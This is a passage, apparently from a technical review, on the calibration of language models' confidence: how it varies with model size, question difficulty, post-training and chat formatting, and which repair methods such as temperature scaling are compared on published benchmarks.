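### Early evidence that size helps

*Scaling Language Models* (2021) reported that DeepMind's Gopher was well calibrated on MMLU. This showed that a large model could be calibrated, but not that its size was the reason. In 2022, the BIG-bench researchers compared a wide range of models and, according to Kadavath and colleagues, found that calibration improved with size.

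Kadavath and colleagues' own experiment better separates size from other differences, because all four of their base models trained on 850 billion tokens. The models had 800 million, 3 billion, 12 billion and 52 billion parameters. Calibration improved with size in almost all cases, on both true/false items and questions with lettered options. The researchers left out smaller models, which did badly on many of the tests.

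*Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (Nori, King and colleagues, 2023) compared GPT-4 with GPT-3.5 on about 2,500 practice questions for the United States medical licensing exam, using the probability of the chosen letter as the model's confidence. When GPT-4's confidence averaged 0.96, 93% of its answers were right, compared with only 55% for GPT-3.5 at a similar confidence.

Nori and colleagues suggest that calibration may improve with scale. But OpenAI has not published GPT-4's size, and the two models they compared also differ in training data and possibly in post-training. The newer, more capable model was better calibrated, which is weaker evidence about size than results from models of different sizes trained in the same way.

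### Small models that are already calibrated

However, Nakkiran and colleagues grouped answers to open questions by meaning and found that base models with fewer than a billion parameters were already well calibrated. They note that earlier studies found a trend with model size on multiple-choice questions, while they found none using their own measure.

The way they measured confidence may explain part of the difference. Suppose that a small model does not know who won a certain prize. If 50 sampled answers name dozens of people, the most common name might appear three times, for a confidence of 0.06, so the model can be overconfident by at most 0.06. With four lettered options, the same model's top confidence must be at least 0.25, and a bias toward A might raise it to 0.40. If A is correct on a quarter of the questions, the model is overconfident by 0.15.

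Small models have more trouble with answer letters, as the results for GPT-2 and Qwen3-0.6B showed. But Qwen3-1.7B had a higher ECE than Qwen3-0.6B, even though its letter preference was weaker.

Another result from Kadavath and colleagues also suggests that letters aren't the whole explanation. They trained their models to predict, from a trivia question alone, their chance of answering it correctly. The task involved no letters, yet the smallest models' predictions were less well calibrated than the largest models'. However, the predictions came from an extra output added to the network, so they show how well a model can learn to estimate its accuracy, not how well calibrated its answers already are.

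Few-shot prompts could also hide a size trend, because solved examples show a small model how to answer. Nakkiran and colleagues used five examples in every experiment, while Kadavath and colleagues tested models with and without examples. But few-shot prompting is unlikely to explain the whole difference between their results, because Kadavath and colleagues found the trend in almost all cases and their tests included few-shot prompts.

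The two studies also compared models differently. Nakkiran and colleagues used accuracy as a stand-in for scale, because developers often don't publish how they trained their models. They combined results from several model families, and differences between families could hide a modest trend within each one. A more direct test would be to ask one series of base models the same questions in both formats.

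### Why accuracy and calibration can part

Kadavath and colleagues found that larger models were both more accurate and better calibrated, but found no noticeable correlation between accuracy and calibration error across BIG-bench tasks. These findings are compatible because the first compares models and the second compares tasks. If a larger model's calibration error is 0.05 lower than a smaller model's on every task, the larger model is better calibrated overall, even if its error is no smaller on easy tasks than on hard ones.

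Accuracy does limit how overconfident a model can be. Mean confidence can't exceed 1, so overconfidence can't exceed 1 minus accuracy. On questions with k options, mean confidence is also at least 1/k if the model's probabilities sum to 1. Therefore

$$\frac{1}{k} - \text{accuracy} \;\le\; \text{mean confidence} - \text{accuracy} \;\le\; 1 - \text{accuracy}$$

With four options and 95% accuracy, a model can be overconfident by at most 0.05 but underconfident by as much as 0.70. At 30% accuracy, these limits are reversed. A highly accurate model therefore cannot be severely overconfident, but it can still be poorly calibrated.

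Nakkiran and colleagues found this limit in their results. When post-trained models or reasoning prompts produced overconfidence, calibration error had little relation to accuracy beyond what the limit required. For underconfident models, the error tended to fall only as accuracy approached 100%.

The limit also helps interpret the medical exam results. GPT-4's overall accuracy was 84% to 87%, depending on the exam and the prompt, and GPT-3.5's was 49% to 59%. If both models had reported 0.96 for every answer, GPT-4 would have been overconfident by about 0.1 and GPT-3.5 by about 0.4. The actual gap between GPT-4's confidence and accuracy at 0.96 was only 0.03, so its answers at that confidence were more accurate than its answers overall. GPT-3.5's answers at 0.96 were about as accurate as its answers overall.

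### Eleven models on six question sets

In a preregistered study, with the analysis plan set in advance, Michael and colleagues tested how confidence changes with question difficulty. They asked eleven models to reason briefly, answer, and state their confidence. On multiple-choice questions, the models gave a probability for every option.

Overall, the models reported 88% confidence in their answers and were right 79% of the time. The table shows the average of the eleven models' results. A positive difference means overconfidence.

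| Question set | Task | Accuracy | Confidence | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ | Science questions, four options | 96.2% | 91.0% | −5.2 |
| SAT-EN | Questions on a passage, four options | 94.4% | 82.0% | −12.4 |
| BoolQ | True/false general knowledge | 82.0% | 92.4% | +10.5 |
| LSAT-AR | Logic puzzles, five options | 58.6% | 84.0% | +25.5 |
| LifeEval | Predicting a person's age at death | 53.4% | 60.6% | +7.2 |
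| HaluEval | Judging whether a given answer is correct | 52.1% | 68.9% | +16.8 |

The overall figures depend on how much weight each set gets. Weighting all six equally gives 80% confidence and 73% accuracy. For HaluEval, "accuracy" is only the share of given answers that were correct.

These are the results for each model on BoolQ and SciQ:

| Model | BoolQ accuracy | BoolQ confidence | SciQ accuracy | SciQ confidence |
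|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 83.1% | 95.6% | 97.3% | 92.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 84.3% | 92.0% | 96.9% | 91.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 84.5% | 95.6% | 97.6% | 93.4% |
| o3 | 86.1% | 82.6% | 98.1% | 82.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.9% | 99.4% | 97.6% | 95.4% |
| Claude Haiku 3 | 78.2% | 89.8% | 94.1% | 84.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 82.9% | 92.9% | 97.1% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4o | 85.3% | 93.3% | 96.9% | 92.0% |
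| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 84.5% | 99.3% | 96.7% | 93.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 78.6% | 90.6% | 95.4% | 94.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.3% | 86.0% | 91.1% | 94.5% |

Every model except o3 was overconfident on BoolQ, and every model except Llama 3.1 8B was underconfident on SciQ. Average confidence was almost the same on both sets, but accuracy was 14 points higher on SciQ. The models Chhikara tested also had similar confidence with and without answer options, although the options made them more accurate.

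The prompts, as well as difficulty, may contribute to the contrast. BoolQ required a single confidence score, while SciQ required a probability for each of four options, which could have led models to assign more probability to the alternatives and so appear underconfident.

For the two Llama models, the choice of questions affected ECE far more than a nearly ninefold increase in size. The larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, had a lower ECE than the smaller one on five of the six sets, but the difference was never more than about 0.06. The larger model's ECE ranged from 0.04 on SciQ to 0.52 on the logic puzzles.

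### The hard-easy effect

The hard-easy effect is overconfidence on hard questions and underconfidence on easy ones. Psychologists described it in people in the 1970s. It arises when confidence changes less with difficulty than accuracy does.

The logic puzzles show this especially clearly, because the same questions were hard for some models and easy for others. DeepSeek-R1, o3 and both Gemini models averaged 96% accuracy and 94% confidence. The other seven averaged 37% accuracy but still 78% confidence. The two groups differed by 59 points in accuracy and only 16 in confidence. This comparison uses 86 of the original 230 puzzles, because Michael and colleagues kept only questions that every model answered in a usable form.

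A simple formula shows how a weak response to difficulty produces both errors. Let a be a model's accuracy on a set of questions, m the accuracy at which its confidence is correct, and b the amount by which its confidence changes for each unit of accuracy. Then

$$\text{confidence} = m + b(a - m), \qquad \text{confidence} - a = (1-b)(m-a)$$

If m is 0.8 and b is 0.3, a model with 40% accuracy has a confidence of 0.68 and is overconfident by 0.28. A model with 95% accuracy has a confidence of about 0.85 and is underconfident by about 0.10. The effect disappears only when b is 1.

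The usual explanation for a low b is noise. A model can judge only imperfectly how likely it is to be right, so its confidence varies less than its accuracy does. As in the earlier example of history and law questions, a model that can't tell easy questions from hard ones can be calibrated overall while underconfident on the easy ones and overconfident on the hard ones, even if it has no bias towards certainty.

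Choosing questions because models fail on them can have the same result. SimpleQA selected questions that were hard for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. This lowers those models' accuracy, but their confidence may not fall to match, because the questions may look no harder than others on the same topics.

Noise can't explain why the models were overconfident on average. Michael and colleagues suggest that models may also lack relevant knowledge without any sign that it is missing. The effect doesn't have to appear with every measure of confidence. Kadavath and colleagues found no correlation between accuracy and the calibration error of their base models' letter probabilities across BIG-bench tasks. If those probabilities had responded weakly to difficulty, the error should have varied with accuracy. The result therefore suggests that they followed difficulty better, although large errors on both the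 easiest and the hardest tasks could also leave no correlation.

### Changing only the difficulty

A logic puzzle differs from a science question in many ways besides difficulty, so comparing existing tests can't isolate the effect of difficulty. Michael and colleagues therefore created LifeEval, in which every question has the same form. The model receives an American's sex and an age that the person has reached, and predicts the person's age at death. It also gives the probability that its prediction is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth, and a smaller margin makes the question harder.

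LifeEval has no answer options, but it has an advantage over ordinary tests. Official life tables give the true probability for each prediction, so the researchers don't have to estimate it from right and wrong answers. If the model predicts age k with a margin of r years, the probability that it is right is

$$\sum_{i=k-r}^{k+r} S_i\, q_i$$

Here S_i is the chance that the person lives to age i, and q_i is the chance that someone who reaches age i dies at that age. For example, suppose a person has reached 90, and q_90, q_91 and q_92 are 0.20, 0.25 and 0.30. The chance that a prediction of 91 is within one year is then 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.25 + 0.60 × 0.30 = 0.58.

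The models lowered their confidence for harder questions, but not by enough. With a margin of one year, their average confidence was 34.2% and the true probability was 9.6%. With a margin of 20 years, their average confidence was 80.5% and the true probability was 92.0%. The margin was in the question, so hidden difficulty alone can't explain their errors.

The size of the hard-easy effect varied greatly between models. Michael and colleagues calculated how much each model's overconfidence rose with difficulty. A value of 0 means no hard-easy effect, and a value near 1 means that confidence hardly changes with difficulty. Claude Haiku 3 scored 0.996, GPT-4o 0.604 and DeepSeek-R1 0.053. The average was 0.732 for the six chat models and 0.168 for the five marketed as reasoning models.

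Some models may have memorised the life tables, which are public. The researchers used another model as a judge and found strong evidence of this in 22% of all responses and in about 71% of those from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The hard-easy effect remained when they analysed only responses with no such evidence. But this analysis included only 45 responses from DeepSeek-R1 and 35 from Gemini 2.5 Pro, so it's uncertain how well these models would do without recalling the tables.

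### Frontier models in 2026

In the more recent *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 four-option multiple-choice questions, kept them private so that models could not have trained on them, and asked 15 models for an answer and a confidence. The table compares a larger model with a smaller one from the same company, with the larger model first. The companies don't publish the sizes, so size is judged here from product names.

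| Models | Accuracy | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 | 76.0%, 69.0% | 0.103, 0.145 | 0.069, 0.096 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 | 74.5%, 70.8% | 0.149, 0.183 | 0.141, 0.110 |
| Claude Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4 | 67.3%, 57.8% | 0.191, 0.251 | 0.124, 0.169 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, 3.1 Flash-Lite | 82.7%, 55.3% | 0.103, 0.367 | 0.086, 0.344 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, 2.5 Flash | 69.4%, 60.6% | 0.213, 0.227 | 0.198, 0.188 |
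| GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini | 76.6%, 72.1% | 0.117, 0.131 | 0.067, 0.091 |

The larger model had the better Brier score in all six pairs, which ffrench-Constant and colleagues interpret as better calibration. But it was also more accurate in every pair, and higher accuracy can itself improve the Brier score. The larger model had the better ECE in only four pairs.

Accuracy alone can't explain the differences in calibration. Claude Opus 4.5 had twice the ECE of Claude Opus 4.6, though the two were almost equally accurate. The paper also emphasizes that the most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, was not the best calibrated. But its Brier score matched that of Claude Opus 4.6 to three decimal places, so this comparison is weak support for the claim.

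The method for handling refusals favoured some models. When a model refused to answer, the researchers recorded a random answer with a confidence of 0.25, which is perfectly calibrated on average. GPT-5 Nano refused 18.7% of the time, often because a question asked for a word from a copyrighted book. The random answers recorded for these refusals may have lowered its ECE to 0.083.

The usual hard-easy effect did not appear in one group of questions, which asked for facts that a model could not know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. The better models reported about 25% confidence, as the prompt instructed them to do when guessing, but were right more often than that. Models can therefore be underconfident on hard questions when it is obvious that they don't know the answer.

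Calibration is much worse on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very difficult academic questions. Only some are multiple-choice, and the rest require short answers. Scale AI publishes a leaderboard for the test and calculates an RMS calibration error from the models' stated confidence. An encyclopedia article, *Humanity's Last Exam*, lists the leaderboard results from 18 February 2026. The last column shows the error each model would have had if it had claimed to be certain of every answer.

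| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Error if always certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 45.9% | 50% | 54% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 34.4% | 46% | 66% |
| GPT-5 Pro | 31.6% | 49% | 68% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24.4% | 67% | 76% |
| GLM 4.5 | 8.3% | 79% | 92% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 5.7% | 83% | 94% |

Gemini's calibration was little better than if its confidence had been 100% on every answer. Claude Opus 4.6 had a lower calibration error despite being less accurate, so its confidence must have been adjusted more to match its accuracy. Both models had an ECE below 0.09 on ffrench-Constant and colleagues' questions, and the difference between the two sets of results is far too large to come from the choice of metric alone.

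Errors in the answer key may make the models look more overconfident than they are. If the key is wrong, a correct answer with a confidence of 0.9 counts as a confident mistake. In July 2025, the research organisation FutureHouse estimated that about 30% of the answers to the text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong, and the test's creators partly reproduced this finding.

Newer models are more accurate on the test. Artificial Analysis, which runs its own evaluations, scores Claude Fable 5 at 55.5% and Claude Opus 5 at 54.9%. A model with 55.5% accuracy that was certain of every answer would have a calibration error of 44.5%, lower than any in the table. A lower calibration error on this test therefore does not by itself show that models have become better at recognising their mistakes.

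## What instruction tuning and the chat format do to calibration

Most people use post-trained assistants, which receive each question inside a chat template. Either the training or the template could change a model's calibration. Post-training usually begins with instruction tuning, in which the model learns from example instructions and replies. Preference training then raises the probability of replies that people prefer. A common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), trains a reward model to predict people's preferences and then trains the assistant to write replies that the reward model scores highly.

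### Early evidence of harm

In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues briefly tested assistants they had made from their base models with RLHF. The assistants seemed very badly calibrated, but dividing their token scores by a temperature of 2.5 largely fixed this on three tests. Because the same temperature worked on all three, RLHF had probably sharpened the models' probabilities fairly uniformly. Kadavath and colleagues warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that changing the temperature can't fix.

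OpenAI (2023) reports in *GPT-4 Technical Report* that the ECE of GPT-4's letter probabilities on part of MMLU rose from 0.007 to 0.074 after post-training. The report's reliability diagrams include all four options. If the ECE does too, the ECE for top answers alone was roughly twice as large, or about 0.15 after post-training. That would be close to the limit, because a model that is right about 86% of the time, as GPT-4 is, can be overconfident by at most 0.14.

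Neither experiment shows whether instruction tuning or preference training did the damage.

### Which stage does the damage

Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, tested the stages separately on LLaMA 7B. For instruction tuning, they trained one model on data from Alpaca, which a GPT model wrote, and another on the same amount of data from OpenAssistant, which volunteers wrote. They then applied RLHF to the Alpaca model. They measured calibration on MMLU, on ordinary text, and on the names of people and things in Wikipedia articles.

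Instruction tuning generally made LLaMA's calibration worse, more so with each pass over the data. Training on Alpaca hurt calibration more than training on OpenAssistant. On MMLU, the model trained on OpenAssistant was better calibrated than the original LLaMA after one pass, but then quickly got worse. Accuracy changed little with further passes, so a fall in accuracy can't explain the rise in ECE.

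Zhu and colleagues suggest that Alpaca did more harm because its replies are less varied. A GPT model expanded 175 human-written tasks into Alpaca's 52,000 examples, many of which are similar in content and format. An analysis found that Alpaca's replies cluster more tightly by meaning, but Zhu and colleagues call their explanation mostly intuition. The two collections also differ in other ways, including who wrote them.

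More training had the opposite effect during pretraining. In Pythia, a family of open base models, MMLU calibration improved with more training steps until the last checkpoint, even though accuracy barely rose. One likely reason for the difference is that instruction tuning repeats a small dataset several times, so the model can fit it too closely, as the older image classifiers did with their training data.

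*Towards Objective Fine-tuning* (2025) links poor calibration after fine-tuning to what the model had already learned. This could happen because, when a model already gives the correct answer a probability of 0.9, fine-tuning can lower the loss on that example only by pushing the probability closer to 1.

RLHF did little further harm to calibration in Zhu and colleagues' experiment, even after three passes. But they ran it with LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small number of added ones. LoRA had also limited the damage from instruction tuning, where the ECE often changed by only about 0.001 between passes. The result doesn't show that preference training is harmless, because they tested only a light form of RLHF on a model that was already poorly calibrated.

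Nakkiran and colleagues found nearly the reverse. Of their three versions of Mistral 7B, only the one with preference training had a large calibration error. The two studies used different preference methods, and one measured calibration mainly on single tokens while the other used the meaning of whole answers. Either stage can evidently harm calibration, depending on the data and how much the training changes the model.

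Fine-tuning doesn't always worsen calibration. *Unveiling Uncertainty* (2024) measured the calibration of LLaVA and Qwen-VL, models that answer questions about images, before and after fine-tuning. Calibration improved on more datasets than it worsened on, though this is weak evidence about text-only questions.

### Why preference training could cause overconfidence

One explanation is that reward models often prefer confident replies, whether or not they are correct. Leng and colleagues found this in a 2025 study, which Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) cite in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*. An assistant trained with these rewards would learn to sound sure. This explains high stated confidence more directly than high probabilities on answer letters, because a bare letter doesn't sound confident or unconfident.

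Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, propose a cause that applies to letters too. Preference data contain pairs of replies to the same prompt x, a preferred reply y_w and a rejected one y_l. After training, the model often favours the preferred reply more strongly than people do:

$$\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi(y_w \mid x) + \pi(y_l \mid x)} > \Pr(\text{people prefer } y_w \text{ to } y_l)$$

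Here π is the probability that the model gives to a reply. If 70% of people prefer one of two replies, the model might give that reply 99% of the pair's total probability, which is called preference collapse. This could happen when the data include only one person's judgement of each pair, because nothing in the data shows that 30% of people would disagree.

Xiao and colleagues argue that the same tendency carries over to multiple-choice questions, where the model puts nearly all its probability on one letter, whether or not that letter is correct. This fits the overconfidence they found in models after preference training, though other causes could produce the same pattern.

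The mathematics of RLHF helps explain why a single temperature can sometimes undo the damage. RLHF usually includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model's probabilities. With a reward r(y) for reply y and a penalty of strength β, the best possible result is

$$p_{\text{new}}(y) \propto p_{\text{old}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Suppose the reward is higher for answers to which the starting model already assigned high probability, so that r(y)/β = 1.5 log p_old(y). The new probability is then proportional to p_old(y)^2.5, and a temperature of 2.5 restores the original probabilities exactly. If the reward were instead higher for certain answers regardless of their original probability, no temperature could remove the distortion. A weaker penalty (smaller β) would make either effect larger.

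### Six models with and without the chat template

Earlier comparisons usually tested a base model with a plain prompt and its post-trained version with a chat template, so they mixed the effects of training and format. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues separated them with six pairs of open models. They tested each base model with a plain prompt, and each post-trained model both with a plain prompt and with its chat template. These are the ECEs of the letter probabilities on MMLU:

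| Model | Base, plain prompt | Post-trained, plain prompt | Post-trained, chat template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |
| Average | 0.062 | 0.193 | 0.220 |

Post-training added an average of 0.13 to the ECE and the template a further 0.03. Both also raised accuracy, by averages of 3.7 and 1.1 percentage points. The increase in ECE from post-training ranged from 0.02 for Llama 3.1 70B to 0.32 for Gemma 3 4B. Without Gemma 3 4B, the average increase would be 0.09.

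The template's effect is harder to isolate because the prompts also differed in wording. The plain prompt introduced "a multiple-choice question (with answer)", while the chat prompt told the model to answer the question. Some of the extra 0.03 could come from the difference in wording.

The paper describes these ECEs as covering all four options, but they look like ECEs for top answers only. With its template, Gemma 3 4B was right 58.1% of the time and had a published ECE of 0.421. If it had been certain of every answer, its ECE would have been 0.42 for top answers and 0.21 for all options. Its Brier score of 0.416 is also too high to cover all options, because with that accuracy and four probabilities that sum to at most 1, the score couldn't exceed about 0.36. Gemma 3 4B therefore seems to have been about as overconfident as its accuracy allowed.

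The paper doesn't give the number of questions, but 15 of the 18 accuracies in its table match whole numbers of correct answers out of 285, which would be five questions from each of MMLU's 57 subjects. With so few questions, a perfectly calibrated model could have a top-answer ECE of around 0.05 by chance, so most of the base models may be better calibrated than the table suggests. The increases in the Gemma models are too large to be due to chance. The template's effect was small but in the same direction for all six models.

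### Asking the model for its confidence

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues then tested three measures that ask for confidence explicitly: P(True), a stated percentage, and a choice of seven phrases from "very low" to "very high". They proposed each of the four options in turn and asked the model how likely it was to be correct. These ECEs cover every option, and only a quarter of the proposed answers are correct, so a model that was certain of every one would get an ECE of 0.75.

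The last two columns of the table differ only in whether the proposed answer appeared in the assistant's turn, as if the model had given it, or in the user's turn. The figures are averages over the six models.

| Measure | Base | Post-trained, plain prompt | Chat template, assistant's answer | Chat template, user's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 0.096 | 0.272 | 0.288 | 0.190 |
| Stated percentage | 0.393 | 0.548 | 0.608 | 0.429 |
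| Stated phrase | 0.340 | 0.453 | 0.501 | 0.240 |

Post-training again caused most of the loss of calibration. The chat template's effect was less consistent than with letter probabilities. It lowered the ECE of P(True) for Llama 3.1 8B and both Qwen3 models, and raised it for the other three. For Llama 3.1 8B, it also lowered the ECE of stated percentages from 0.649 to 0.513.

### The same answer in the assistant's turn and the user's turn

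Kadavath and colleagues' base models had no way to distinguish their own text from anyone else's, but a chat template marks who wrote each message. On average, the post-trained models were more confident in an answer when it appeared in the assistant's turn than when it appeared in the user's. The difference was 0.16 for P(True), 0.18 for stated percentages and 0.27 for phrases. ECE was also higher for answers in the assistant's turn for every model and measure, and 15 of the 18 differences were statistically significant.

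GPT-5.2 showed the same pattern on MMLU, with ECEs 0.08 to 0.11 higher for answers in the assistant's turn. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also tested the open models on mathematics problems, TruthfulQA and a version of MMLU without options. On all three, the average ECE was 0.06 to 0.18 higher in the assistant's turn.

They call this an ownership bias. In their interpretation, a model treats having given an answer as a reason to think the answer is right, since otherwise it would have given a different one. The result is surprising because sycophancy, the tendency of assistants to agree with users, should have raised confidence in the user's answers instead.

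However, the researchers, not the models, chose the answers in the assistant's turn, and they used all four options, including ones that a model would never have picked. The experiment therefore measures the effect of presenting an answer as the model's own, which could be larger or smaller for answers that a model really gave. The wording also differed, at least for stated confidence, where models judged "your answer" in one version and "the answer" in the other. The position in the chat may therefore not account for the whole effect.

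Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest using the bias to improve calibration by moving a model's answer into the user's turn before asking the model how confident it is. This needs no training or answer key, and it needs no token probabilities when the model states its confidence. For phrases, it brought the average ECE below that of the base models.

The improvement is less impressive than it looks, because three-quarters of the proposed answers are wrong and confidence is too high, so anything that lowers confidence will reduce the ECE. With answers in the assistant's turn, the average confidences in the four options added up to between 198% and 315%, depending on the measure. Moving the answers to the user's turn lowered these totals to between 135% and 243%, still well above 100%.

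Moving the answers lowered the average Brier score of P(True) from 0.297 to 0.208. This was still worse than the 0.188 a model would score by giving every option a confidence of 0.25, regardless of the question. Results varied a lot between models and measures. When the two Qwen3 models rated the user's answers with phrases, their Brier scores were only about 0.06.

A person using an assistant also usually wants to know whether the one answer it gave is right. If the assistant is right 80% of the time, the same cut in confidence could make it underconfident. The experiment doesn't test this, because it gives each of the three wrong options as much weight as the correct one.

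### How temperature scaling works

Temperature scaling, the repair that Kadavath and colleagues used, divides every token score z_i by the same number T before the softmax:

$$p_i(T) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Researchers usually choose the T that gives the lowest log loss on a set of questions with known answers. They can also apply T directly to probabilities by raising each one to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to sum to 1.

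Suppose a model gives one of four options a probability of 0.95 and each of the others 0.0167. The top option is then 57 times as likely as any other. A temperature of 2.5 raises this ratio to the power of 0.4, which reduces it to about 5.04. The top option gets 5.04/(5.04 + 3), or about 0.63, and each of the others gets about 0.12.

Dividing all the scores by the same positive number keeps them in the same order, so the model chooses the same answer and its accuracy doesn't change. The method's main attraction is that it corrects overconfidence without giving up anything the model learned in post-training.

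Temperature scaling can still change how answers to different questions rank by confidence. Suppose a second question has only two options, one at 0.90 and the other at 0.10. A temperature of 2.5 lowers the 0.90 to 0.71, but it lowers the first question's answer from 0.95 to 0.63, which reverses their order. Temperature scaling can therefore raise or lower the AUROC a little.

### Where one temperature fails

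The right temperature can differ between tests. In the example, T = 2.5 is correct if answers with a confidence of 0.95 are right 63% of the time. On an easier test, such answers might be right 90% of the time, and the same temperature would make the model underconfident by 0.27.

The number of options also matters. The table shows what happens to a top probability of 0.95 at a temperature of 2.5 when the other options share the rest equally:

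| Options | Top probability after scaling |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.76 |
| 4 | 0.63 |
| 10 | 0.46 |

If the model was right 63% of the time in all three formats, a temperature chosen for four-option questions would leave it overconfident on true/false questions and underconfident on ten-option questions. Kim and Kang found that changing the prompt can cause similar miscalibration.

A single temperature also can't correct errors in opposite directions. The model in the earlier example, which was underconfident in history and overconfident in law, would need a temperature below 1 for history and above 1 for law. The best single temperature would barely change either error.

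Extreme confidence can be hard to correct. *Rational Tuning of LLM Cascades via Probabilistic Modeling* (2025) reports that GPT-4o mini had a raw confidence of exactly 1.0 on 45.7% of MMLU questions, and GPT-4o on 22.7%. If the recorded probabilities of the other options are all 0, temperature scaling can't lower the 1.0. A correction that maps confidences to new values can replace 1.0 with the share of those answers that are right, but it gives the right and wrong answers the same new value. The paper's correction brought the average ECE below 0.05 on most tests, but left it at 0.074 on the medical questions of MedMCQA.

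### Other repairs

The main alternatives differ in what they change and in what they require:

| Repair | What it changes | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| One temperature | All token scores, by the same factor | Questions with known answers |
| Input-dependent temperature | All token scores, by a factor chosen for each input | Known answers, usually from several tasks, and access to the model's internal state |
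| Base model as a reference | All token scores, by the same factor | The base model and questions without answers |
| Calibration-aware fine-tuning | The model's weights | Questions with known answers, and further training |
| Answer in the user's turn | The prompt that asks for confidence | Nothing beyond an extra request |

A small extra network can compute an input-dependent temperature from the model's internal state, as in *Thermometer* (2024), by Shen and colleagues. This temperature could sharpen the probabilities on history questions and flatten them on law questions, if the internal state indicates which kind of question the model is overconfident about. The network must be trained on questions with known answers, so it may still set a poor temperature on a task unlike those in its training data.

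Using the base model as a reference avoids the need for an answer key. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator*, from 2025, introduced DACA, which chooses the temperature that brings the post-trained model's probabilities closest to the base model's. DACA uses only questions on which both models choose the same answer, because post-training can teach a model new things. If the base model gives the correct option a probability of 0.1 and the post-trained model gives it 0.9, matching the base model would make the post-trained model badly underconfident.

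Leaving out those questions means that even a well-calibrated base model will tend to be underconfident on the rest, because agreement between the models is evidence that an answer is right.

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs*, found a way to use the other questions as well. They computed the probabilities each layer would give the answer letters if it were the last layer. When the base and post-trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B chose the same answer, their probabilities stayed similar through most of the layers, but the post-trained model ended up more confident. When they chose different answers, their probabilities diverged sharply at one intermediate layer.

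The Dual-Align method chooses the temperature with two goals. The first, as in DACA, is to match the base model's final probabilities. The second is to match the base model in how evenly the score of the predicted answer is spread over the layers after the split. This second goal gets more weight on questions where the split is sharper. The result is still a single temperature, so using it requires neither the base model nor extra computation.

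These are the ECEs on MMLU:

| Post-trained model | Uncorrected | DACA | Dual-Align | Temperature fitted with known answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.108 | 0.078 | 0.029 | 0.015 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.167 | 0.051 | 0.024 | 0.023 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.238 | 0.168 | 0.052 | 0.052 |

Dual-Align performed close to as well as a temperature fitted with known answers, which is about the best it could do, because both methods adjust only the temperature. Dual-Align doesn't need an answer key, but it has all the limitations of using a single temperature.

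The gains were much smaller for two other Qwen2.5 models. For the 7-billion-parameter version, the ECE was 0.207 without correction, 0.103 with DACA and 0.094 with Dual-Align. For the 32-billion version, it was 0.113, 0.110 and 0.092. The same comparison of sizes lists an uncorrected ECE of 0.238 for the 14-billion version instead of 0.167. This is probably a copying error, because 0.238 is also the figure for Gemma 3 27B.

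Luo and colleagues also tested parts of the method separately on Llama 3.1 8B. Matching only the final probabilities, on all questions, barely helped, with an ECE of 0.103. Matching only the spread over later layers gave 0.061. The exact layer of the split may matter less than they suggest, since starting three-quarters of the way through the network on every question gave 0.028, about the same as the full method in their main comparison.

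Xiao and colleagues' method, calibration-aware fine-tuning, trains the post-trained model further on multiple-choice questions with known answers. It uses log loss, which works directly against preference collapse because it is a proper score. They report that the method greatly reduces confidence in wrong answers and slightly raises confidence in right ones. Across several models, the ECE fell from 0.142–0.201 to 0.024–0.065, and the models kept their other abilities.

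Too much of this training can make the model overconfident again. Xiao and colleagues therefore propose a second version for models trained further to improve accuracy. It sorts the training questions into bins by the model's confidence, measures the accuracy in each bin, and trains the model to bring its confidence closer to that accuracy. It repeats these steps as the confidences change.

They justify the second version with a theoretical threshold, the highest accuracy that a perfectly calibrated model can reach. They argue that above this threshold, a model has to trade accuracy against calibration. But setting the confidence in every answer to the model's overall accuracy brings the ECE of top answers to zero at almost any accuracy, so calibration in this sense doesn't force a trade-off. More likely, long training fits the practice questions too closely, so the confidence learned on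 them is too high for new questions.

The choice of repair often depends on access to the model. Developers can use any of them. Outside researchers can fine-tune an open model or compare it with its base version, if the developer has released one. For a commercial assistant that returns only text, they can move the answer to the user's turn or use questions with known answers to learn a correction to the assistant's stated confidence.

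## Reasoning before answering

Many assistants write out their reasoning before they answer, because they were prompted or trained to. Developers train reasoning models, such as DeepSeek-R1, to write long chains of reasoning, mainly by rewarding correct final answers. The probability of an answer letter then measures something different than when the model answers directly, because it depends on the reasoning as well as the question, and the reasoning has usually already determined the answer.

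### Why the letter probability approaches 1

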